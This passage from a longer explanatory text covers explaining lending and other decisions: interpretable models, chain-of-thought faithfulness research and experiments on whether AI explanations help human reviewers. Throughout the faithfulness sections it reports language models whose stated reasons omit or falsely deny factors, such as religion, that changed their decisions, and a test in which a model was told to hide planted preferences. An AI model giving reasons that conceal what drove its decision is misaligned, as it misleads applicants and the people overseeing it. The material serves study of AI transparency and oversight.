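Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models to post-hoc explanations where the models are appropriate. They cite Rudin, who argued in 2019 that designers should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) repeats Rudin's warning that methods such as SHAP and LIME may be unfaithful, and says that interpretable models are often preferable for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data.

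An interpretable model that adds up points removes one source of conflict. In such a model, comprehensiveness is the total contribution of the named factors, and sufficiency is the total contribution of all the others. The two always add up to the same number, so an explanation that does better on one measure also does better on the other. On the hypothetical scorecard, the applicant scored 45 points below the average. Bank references and occupation account for 35 of those points and everything else for 10, and no other pair of items does better on either measure.

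The lender would still have to choose a reference profile, and it might have several equally accurate simple models to choose from. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this where the two sides had opposed interests. Whether people catch more mistakes when they can follow the model is a separate question.

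Babic and Cohen accept that in some cases the most accurate algorithms cannot be interpretable, so choosing an interpretable model can mean losing accuracy. They want institutions to face this trade-off openly instead of relying on post-hoc explanations to avoid it.

On tabular data, such as credit records, interpretable models often perform almost as well as opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three models of each kind on seven datasets, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. The opaque model XGBoost was at most 0.02 ahead of the best interpretable model on five datasets, 0.064 ahead on another, and slightly behind on the last.

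However, the best interpretable model was usually XNNTab itself, a neural network that the paper classes as fully interpretable but that many people would find harder to follow than a scorecard. XGBoost's lead over the better of the other two interpretable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, ranged from 0.015 to 0.19. The loss in performance therefore depends heavily on how simple the model has to be.

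On the German Credit data, Krishna and colleagues' logistic regression classified 74% of applicants correctly, compared with 75% for their random forest (a large collection of decision trees), 70% for their neural network and 69% for their gradient-boosted trees. On the COMPAS data, all four models scored between 82% and 84%. Using a complex model on these datasets would have made the decisions harder to explain with almost no gain in accuracy. Both datasets are small, though, and a lender with millions of records might gain more from one.

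*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two earlier studies. In one, which covered 16 classification tasks in drug research, opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but the difference was limited. The other, on public policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

A lender may have to try several interpretable models to find a good one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the best methods varied with the characteristics of the data in a pattern the researchers could identify. The results were less predictable for classification, which includes sorting applicants into likely defaulters and likely repayers. Methods that search for especially simple structures took significantly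 longer to train.

Interpretable models are least feasible when the raw data are complex. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, simple models often have modest or low accuracy on complex tasks, while deep neural networks can extract useful information from data with very many inputs. In a medical scan, for example, one pixel means little by itself, so a table of points for each pixel would be neither accurate nor easy to understand. Few people could follow a credit scorecard with a thousand items either, although an auditor could still check any line of it.

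Accuracy matters to applicants as well as lenders, since a less accurate model may refuse more people who would have repaid. A lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by training an interpretable model on the same records and comparing the errors. If the interpretable model is almost as accurate, the lender has little excuse for sending applicants reasons that depend on its choice of explanation software. If it is much less accurate, the lender has a good argument for keeping the complex model, but should then commit to one explanation method in advance and let an outsider check the letters.

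## When a language model writes its own reasons

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can ask the model to explain its decisions instead of using separate explanation software. The model will write an explanation in plain language and fit it to the applicant's file, which a list of Shapley values or a standard phrase cannot do. But nothing in the way the model produces this explanation guarantees that it matches how the model reached the decision.

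Shapley values can mislead, but they are calculated from the model's actual scores for altered versions of the application. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting the next word from the text so far. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaithCoT-Bench* that training mainly rewards correct answers and puts little emphasis on whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached them.

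Reasons that the model writes after its decision cannot have influenced that decision. Step-by-step text that it writes first, called a chain of thought, can, because the model predicts each new word from everything before it, including its own reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe the process as two stages:

P(reasoning and answer | question) = P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question and reasoning)

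P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". The question appears in both stages, so a detail in a loan application can affect the answer directly without appearing in the reasoning. It can also affect the first stage, leading the model to argue for refusal without mentioning it.

### Changing one detail

The standard test looks for details that affect the decision but do not appear in the reasons:

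1. Give the model an application and record its decision and reasons.
2. Change one detail, leave everything else the same, and run the model again.
3. Keep the cases in which the decision changes.
4. Check whether the reasons in those cases mention the detail.

Suppose a lender runs 200 loan applications through a model twice, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion the second time. The model's decision changes for 20 applicants, and its written reasons mention religion for 5 of them.

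- Acknowledgment rate = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%
- Unacknowledged share = (20 ÷ 200) × (1 − 0.25) = 7.5%

For 15 of the 200 applicants, the decision changed but the reasons did not mention religion. A lender needs this count as well as the acknowledgment rate. If another model's decision changed for 60 applicants and its reasons mentioned religion for 30 of them, its acknowledgment rate would be higher, at 50%, but the other 30 applicants would receive reasons that left religion out.

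Language models can also give different answers to the same application, so chance may explain some of the 20 changes. Chance should produce about as many new approvals as new refusals. A split of 11 to 9 would be no evidence that religion mattered, but a split of 18 to 2 would be strong evidence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reviews early versions of the test, which planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Turpin and colleagues concluded in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. It concluded that reading their reasoning is useful for spotting undesired behavior but should not be relied on alone.

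Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small models. One of their hints was a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. For every hint, the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

### Loans, hiring and admissions

A professor's hint is an artificial influence. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) applied the test to decisions about people. Seven models from 2025 decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. The researchers used a language model to suggest factors that might affect these decisions and to write two versions of each application, one emphasizing the factor and one removing or reducing it. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance could explain and if the models cited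 it in their reasons in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. It refused one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

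Most of the hidden effects on loan decisions were between 2 and 5 percentage points. All the gender effects favored women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favored minority applicants. Two models also approved more applications written in a formal tone, a spurious feature that a lender would probably not think to check. These effects are small, but a lender that read only the models' stated reasons would miss them. US law prohibits creditors from treating applicants differently by sex, race or religion in either direction.

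Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models. In loan cases it sometimes added that they were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues counted these remarks as citing the demographic factor. A model could therefore pass their test by falsely denying that a factor mattered, which would mislead an applicant more than not mentioning it would.

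To check their method, the researchers instructed one model to favor or disfavor particular factors without revealing this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 planted preferences. But it can find only factors that someone or something suggests, and some edits may change more than the intended detail. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested factors for that reason.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that adding demographic details to otherwise unchanged clinical cases altered 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. Some of these changes may be justified, since such details can be clinically relevant. In other cases the details changed the explanation but not the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and medical explanations that were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

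### Checking the factors a model cites

A model can also make the reverse error and cite a factor that made no difference. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six language models 150 questions in the style of a US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts it said were behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

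This figure probably overstates the problem. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini attributed all three to one genetic syndrome. Removing the cleft palate and the small jaw did not change its answer, so the researchers classified those features as cited but unused. But the heart defect alone may have been enough to support the diagnosis. The test has the same weakness as one that removes only the bankruptcy from an application that also shows a very low income.

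The test can also err in the other direction. When the researchers reworded the newborn question three times without changing the facts, GPT-4o-mini answered one version differently. So if an answer changes after a concept is removed, the cause may be the new wording rather than the missing concept.

Removing a cited concept changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, a result that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalize them. Overlapping evidence may also explain the result. If several findings support a correct answer, the model may still reach it when any one of them is removed. Removing concepts in pairs or larger groups would help to distinguish these explanations.

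### Measurements on newer models

The most detailed recent test, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models that anyone can download, several of them from 2026. The researchers gave each model information about the user's preferences, such as political views, then checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to it. The second check is stricter than looking for a mention of the preference, because a model can mention a preference in passing and then follow it without saying so.

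Every model recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Every model also recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool (a program the model uses to look things up) than when it was in the user's message. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another.

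A second language model judged the same reasoning and found more recorded decisions for every model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the main comparisons held. Gema and colleagues did not test loan decisions. If the comparisons also hold for lending, a model that looks up an applicant's credit report could leave more out of its reasons than tests on typed-in applications would suggest.

The leading commercial models are harder to compare because their developers measure faithfulness in different ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what developers had published by mid-October 2026. Anthropic's reports on its latest models still showed unfaithful reasoning, though its more powerful models scored better. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than a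 previous-generation model's. No leading developer had published results from a full set of faithfulness tests.

### What an unmentioned factor proves

When Claude Sonnet 4 attributed a loan rejection to the applicant's debts and did not mention religion, the debts may still have affected the decision. With much lower debts, the applicant might have received the loan regardless of religion, and the stated reason would then be true but incomplete. To find out whether it was false, a tester would have to vary the debts and see whether the decision ever changed.

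Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. When the reasoning left out the hint, they replaced the whole text with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had helped to produce the original answer even though it did not mention the hint.

They also generated many responses to each question, reasoning that if a model leaves out the hint only for brevity, some of its responses should mention it. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the researchers placed the hint in formatting code or marked the suggested answer with black squares, extra attempts made little difference. Brevity may therefore explain some omissions but not others.

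The 90% figure is less reassuring for someone who receives a single explanation. A model that mentioned a factor in 13% of its responses would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, but only about one applicant in eight would see it in their letter.

Incomplete reasons can also break the law. A US lender must state every principal reason for a refusal, so citing an applicant's debts accurately would not excuse it for omitting another factor that mattered as much. The distinction between false and incomplete reasons is more useful to a developer, who needs to know whether to ask the model for longer explanations or stop relying on them.

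### Answers settled before the reasoning

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it settled on an answer early. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the probe succeeds before the reasoning reaches a conclusion, the model may not have needed the rest of the reasoning to produce its answer.

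Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from their internal activations. *Reasoning Theater* compares these probes with a second language model, which read the reasoning so far and identified the answer it indicated, if any. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the final answer near the start, long before the second model could. The researchers call such reasoning performative because it continues to look like deliberation after the activations indicate a confident answer.

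On graduate-level science questions, a reader given DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning became more accurate as the text grew at almost the same rate as a probe of the model's activations. The researchers measured the difference between the two rates, with zero meaning that they were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.012 on the science questions and 0.417 on general-knowledge questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.227 and 0.435, so even on the hard science questions its text did not track its activations closely.

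Changes of direction in the text were often genuine. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift between answers, though the shift did not consistently happen at the same point in the text.

A probe can show that a model's activations predict its answer without showing that they cause it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested for both in five small models. On most tasks, probes using only activations from just before the reasoning began could distinguish future "yes" and "no" answers very well. The researchers then pushed the activations toward the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, and did so more often than equally strong pushes in random directions.

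In one case, a model wrote a true statement and correctly answered a question about sports. After the researchers pushed it toward the opposite answer, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave that opposite answer. This resembles human confabulation, except that the researchers knew what had changed the answer because they had changed it themselves. In another test, on a reasoning model, the same technique rarely changed the answer, so the result may not apply to the models that lenders would use today.

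### When the written steps are needed

The value of written reasoning depends on the task. The table compares the accuracy of some small models when they answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning first, in the studies by Cox and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues.

| Task and model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (OLMo2-7B) | 24% | 53% |
| Logical deduction (Gemma 2 9B) | 65% | 90% |
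| Spotting anachronisms (Gemma 2 9B) | 87% | 88% |
| Judging social behavior (Gemma 2 9B) | 90% | 89% |
| Commonsense questions (Mistral-7B) | 71% | 69% |

In Cox and colleagues' study, the probes were weakest on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. This suggests that the models worked out many of those answers as they wrote. On social behavior, the probes were almost perfect and the reasoning did not improve accuracy.

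Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B. When the model strongly favored an answer before reasoning, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives and usually kept that answer.

A decision about a person can involve both kinds of task. Working out whether a family's income is below a benefit limit may take several calculations, and the model may need the written steps to get them right. Judging whether an applicant seems reliable is more like judging social behavior, so the written steps may contribute little to the answer. Neither study tested loan or hiring decisions, so this is only an analogy.

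Newer models may need less written reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without any written reasoning than earlier models could. This makes it riskier to assume that a model used the steps it wrote.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits other information from the question that affected the answer. A model might need to write out an applicant's debt ratio to calculate it correctly, but be more likely to overlook a high ratio for applicants of one religion than another, without mentioning religion.

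### Defending an answer and losing the thread

Shen and colleagues distinguish post-hoc reasoning, in which the model writes steps to justify an answer that is already fixed, from spurious reasoning chains, in which the steps look coherent but do not properly connect the question to the answer. For example, suppose a lender allows debts of up to 40% of income and an applicant's debts are 30%. In post-hoc reasoning, a model that already favors refusal might write that 30% leaves too little room for emergencies. In a spurious reasoning chain, a model might state both figures correctly and then conclude that the applicant is over the limit.

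Two experts labeled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Of the chains they judged unfaithful, 42% were post-hoc and 58% were spurious. The most common signs of unfaithfulness were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%).

The experts judged 77% of the chains behind correct answers to be faithful, compared with 48% of those behind wrong answers. Bolla and colleagues found the opposite pattern, as the cited concepts had less effect on correct answers than on wrong ones. They tested a concept's effect by removing it, whereas the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness in the text. The experts could not observe how the models had reached their answers, so they may have missed smooth, plausible reasoning that was false.

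Errors in a model's stated reasoning may not reveal what caused them. When Cox and colleagues pushed models toward wrong answers, some invented false facts that supported the new answer. Others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow. The second kind looks like a simple error in reasoning, but the same push caused both. A reviewer who finds a contradiction in the reasons for a refusal has good grounds to question the refusal, but can't tell from the text alone whether the model made a mistake or was defending an answer.

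### Predicting the next decision

The best evidence in favor of written reasons comes from testing whether they help an observer predict the model's decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as predicting heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave. Each model made a decision about one case and explained it. Five other language models, acting as observers, then predicted the model's decision in a similar case that differed in one or two facts, once without the explanation and once with it.

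The researchers calculated the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed. If an observer predicted 80% of the new decisions correctly without explanations and 86% with them, the result would be:

(86% − 80%) ÷ (100% − 80%) = 30%

Across the 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, so they contain information about how models decide. The reduction was largest for diabetes predictions, at 43% on average, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

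Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one from someone who knew only the outcome. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family (Claude instead of GPT, for example) that had given the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with an outsider's guesses for the same reason. The models' own explanations helped more than the substitutes, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it did not depend on any special access a model has to its own workings.

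Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

In the income task, changing a person's education or occupation made explanations more misleading than usual, but changing race or sex did not. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the main problem is models' difficulty in describing how they use relevant facts, not deliberate hiding of social bias. This is compatible with the hidden effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because a factor that changes only 4% of loan decisions would hardly affect an observer's average accuracy. An explanation could therefore help an observer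 predict most decisions and still leave out illegal discrimination.

A model can also write its own counterfactual explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested these by running the models on the changed inputs. With each doubling in model size, the share of changes that reversed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points. The changes also stayed close to the original text. But Arcuschin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models could not reliably find the smallest change and often altered too much or too little.

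A lender could run the same check before telling an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval. If the model still refuses the application with the higher income, the advice is wrong. If it approves, the advice is true for that change, but the check does not rule out a hidden effect of religion. The lender would have to test that separately by changing only the religion.

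## Whether an explanation helps people catch a wrong decision

A lender can test an explanation by rerunning its model, but many institutions rely on a loan officer, recruiter or caseworker instead. That person sees the model's recommendation and an explanation of it, and is supposed to overrule the recommendation if it is wrong. This protects applicants only if the explanation makes wrong recommendations easier to spot.

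Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people made either-or judgments. People who had AI advice with explanations were more accurate than people who had no advice, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but more accurate than people who had AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). A standard deviation here measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. In an experiment on used-car prices described below, it was 11.5 percentage points. At that size, advice with explanations would raise accuracy by about six percentage points, only about one of which would come from the explanations.

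Even the advantage of explanations is doubtful, because it was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. Haag rated each study for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. The advantage was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it could easily be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall advantage fell to 0.07, and the interval included zero.

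The differences between types of explanation were small enough to be due to chance. Feature attributions improved on advice without an explanation by 0.11 and examples of similar cases by 0.07, while counterfactual explanations were slightly worse, at −0.02. A lender therefore has little reason to expect its loan officers to do better if it replaces a list of factors with a counterfactual.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

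Haag's analysis measures the share of decisions that people got right. This is a good measure of a tool that is meant to raise that share, but a poor measure of a safeguard against the model's mistakes. When people have advice on an either-or question, they can be right in two ways, by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice:

accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × R

Here p is the share of the model's recommendations that are right, A is the share of right recommendations that people accept, and R is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject. Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations, so it lowers R. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so it requires both A and R to be high.

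Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 recommendations from a model that is right 95% of the time. The lender then adds explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (out of 950) | 855 | 874 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (out of 50) | 20 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 875 | 884 |

With the explanations, the officer catches only half as many of the model's mistakes as before, even though overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 88.4%. The lender could have had 950 correct decisions without an officer by accepting every recommendation, so the only reason to have the review is to catch the other 50.

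An explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell right advice from wrong. If a model is right a fraction p of the time, and an explanation makes people accept both its right and wrong advice d percentage points more often, accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d points. Accuracy therefore rises whenever the model is right more than half the time. For example, if the model is right 75% of the time, accepting both kinds of advice 10 points more often raises accuracy by 5 points.

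A simple check is to subtract the share of wrong advice people accept from the share of right advice they accept. A difference of zero means they can't tell the two apart. In the table, the difference falls from 30 points (90% minus 60%) to 12 points (92% minus 80%).

### Experiments that separate right advice from wrong

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the advice was right in 75% of cases. Half the participants also saw the model's written explanation.

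| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct decisions | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Mishra and colleagues found that people accepted right advice more often when it came with explanations, and their accuracy rose. They also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, though this drop could be due to chance. Acceptance was about 10 points higher for right advice than for wrong advice without explanations and 12 points higher with them, so people could barely tell good advice from bad either way. There was no reliable sign that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently.

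Every participant could have reached 75% accuracy by accepting all of the model's advice. Across the experiment, participants overruled the model in 30.5% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In a review of 106 experiments cited by Mishra and colleagues, people working with AI also did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

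These participants never found out whether their answers were correct, which might have kept them from learning when to be suspicious. But feedback did not solve the problem in another experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told 320 participants after every decision whether they had been right. Participants predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

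The researchers expected persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ reliably between the four groups. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase seemed to come largely from wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. This last result is less certain because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

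People followed the extremely persuasive explanations less often than the neutral ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off, and took much longer to respond. About 30% of the participants who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, but that difference could be due to chance.

### The MIT Solve experiment

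The tasks in the online experiments had clear answers and no consequences for anyone. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied a real selection process at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with social aims. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 proposals submitted to a 2024 health equity competition should advance past the first stage. Depending on the condition, they worked alone, saw a recommendation from GPT-4, or saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

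The first draft, from 2024, mainly reported how the AI changed the screeners' behavior. Screeners with AI recommendations failed proposals 9 percentage points more often than those without. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, such as its quality, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale. The effects were similar for experts and community screeners. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Future of Decision-Making*, called the version with rationales "particularly effective".

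The latest version of the paper compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel and reaches a less favorable conclusion, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Recommendations improved the screeners' decisions only when they came without rationales, although screeners followed recommendations with rationales more often. With rationales, screeners were especially likely to accept a recommendation to reject, so they turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced.

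The change of conclusion shows that treating compliance as a benefit is misleading. In 2024, the rationales looked effective because people followed them. Once the researchers measured whether people were right to do so, recommendations without rationales performed better.

The panel's verdict is an expert opinion, and may be wrong about some proposals. The result is still worrying for lenders and employers, because if they follow bad advice to reject someone, the mistake tends to stay hidden. Lenders, like funders, rarely learn how the applicants they turned down would have done.

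### Why readers become less critical

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which explanations with no useful content increased trust. Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations from language models raised people's confidence in wrong answers even when they added no information. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) call such narratives "trust heuristics", or shortcuts people use to decide whether to trust a system.

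Part of the used-car experiment tested one such shortcut. Some participants saw the overall advice along with separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed, so participants could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was right.

Participants treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, even though both came from the same model and could share the same mistake. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. A loan officer could make the same error when a credit model and a written rationale both point to refusal, if the rationale was written to fit the model's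 score.

A reader's opinion of the decision also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw a picture and a short text presenting a moral scenario, along with an AI verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable and a chain of reasoning for that verdict. The researchers left some chains intact and planted one flaw in each of the others: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

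| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.9 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.2 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.3 |

Trust in the system correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who agreed with the verdict or trusted the system were less likely to report an error, but these correlations were weaker (−0.29 and −0.45). Participants who missed a planted flaw trusted the system about as much as those who had read an intact chain.

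These correlations don't establish that agreement makes people careless. Some participants may have disagreed with the verdict because they had noticed the flaw. But if agreement does reduce scrutiny, a loan officer who already expects an applicant to default will be a poor check on a model that predicts it. The applicant has more reason to look for a mistake, and knows their own finances, but usually sees only a short notice. None of these experiments tested people on decisions about themselves.

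Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, and they are common. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning chains they collected from six AI models. Some may have been harmless, since writers often skip steps that readers can easily supply. A model's failure to mention an applicant's religion would be harder to spot than any of the planted flaws, because a loan officer who sees only one application has nothing to compare it with.

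Explanations can also draw attention away from the case being decided. Mishra and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model reached its prediction made them less likely to notice large errors.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, measured this shift with eye-tracking glasses. They asked 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job, to accept or decline suggested changes to a schedule. The suggestions came either alone or with short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". With the reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

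Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way, and their confidence hardly changed. Rollwagen and colleagues did not report whether participants missed more bad suggestions, so looking less at the schedule may have done no harm. But a planner would find out from the schedule that a suggestion was wrong. The latest MIT Solve paper describes a similar mechanism, in which screeners read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal.

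The first draft of that paper contains a partial exception. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation overruled it more often, especially when it came with a rationale. The researchers did not control how much anyone clicked, so these screeners may have been skeptical from the start. Still, the result suggests that a rationale can give a skeptical reader something to check.

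### Explanations that make the answer easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations rarely help people outperform an AI system because they rarely help people verify its answer. On this view, an explanation is useful to a decision-maker if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch.

A faithful explanation accurately reports what a model's output depended on, but it may not help anyone verify the decision. Suppose a model refuses a loan, and its explanation correctly states that the applicant's short credit history added 1.93 to the log-odds of default. The loan officer now knows what the output depended on, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. If the explanation instead cites a payment missed in March, the officer can check the bank record and would have good reason to overrule the refusal if it shows the payment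 was made on time.

An explanation can help most with errors that someone can check when the decision is made. A caseworker can compare a family's stated assets with a $100,000 limit and see whether the model applied the rule correctly. An employer can check whether a rejected candidate lacks a required license. No document shows whether a borrower will repay next year, so even a faithful explanation of a prediction gives the reader much less to check.

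A faithful explanation could still give the reader grounds to object if it revealed an improper reason, such as the applicant's religion.

The used-car results fit Fok and Weld's account. Mishra and colleagues point out that the explanations described how the model had reached its advice but added no new evidence about the car. A buyer who could not judge the price from the photographs and specifications could not judge it any better after reading the explanation. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which contradictions within an explanation, which readers can check for without knowing the right answer, reduced people's reliance on wrong answers in particular.

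A stronger test is to give people evidence without a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore gave those 280 sentences to people, with ten different forms of assistance, and used the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest.

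People relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, this evidence helped them where the fact-checker was right and did not hurt them where it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the fact-checker judged the easy sentences and people with this evidence judged the difficult ones, compared with 89.3% when people judged the difficult ones without assistance.

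This is good evidence that the form of assistance matters, and it supports Fok and Weld's account. But showing only the evidence also removed the verdict, and some of the benefit may have come from people having no answer to copy. The MIT Solve result is also hard to reconcile with a simple account, since screeners there did better with a verdict and no explanation. They still had the full proposal, and may have been more inclined to read it when given only a recommendation.

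A lender could apply the same idea by showing a loan officer the late payments and income records that the model weighed most heavily, but not the model's recommendation. The choice of records would still influence the officer. If the lender showed only unfavorable ones, the officer could probably guess the recommendation.

### A measure of error verifiability

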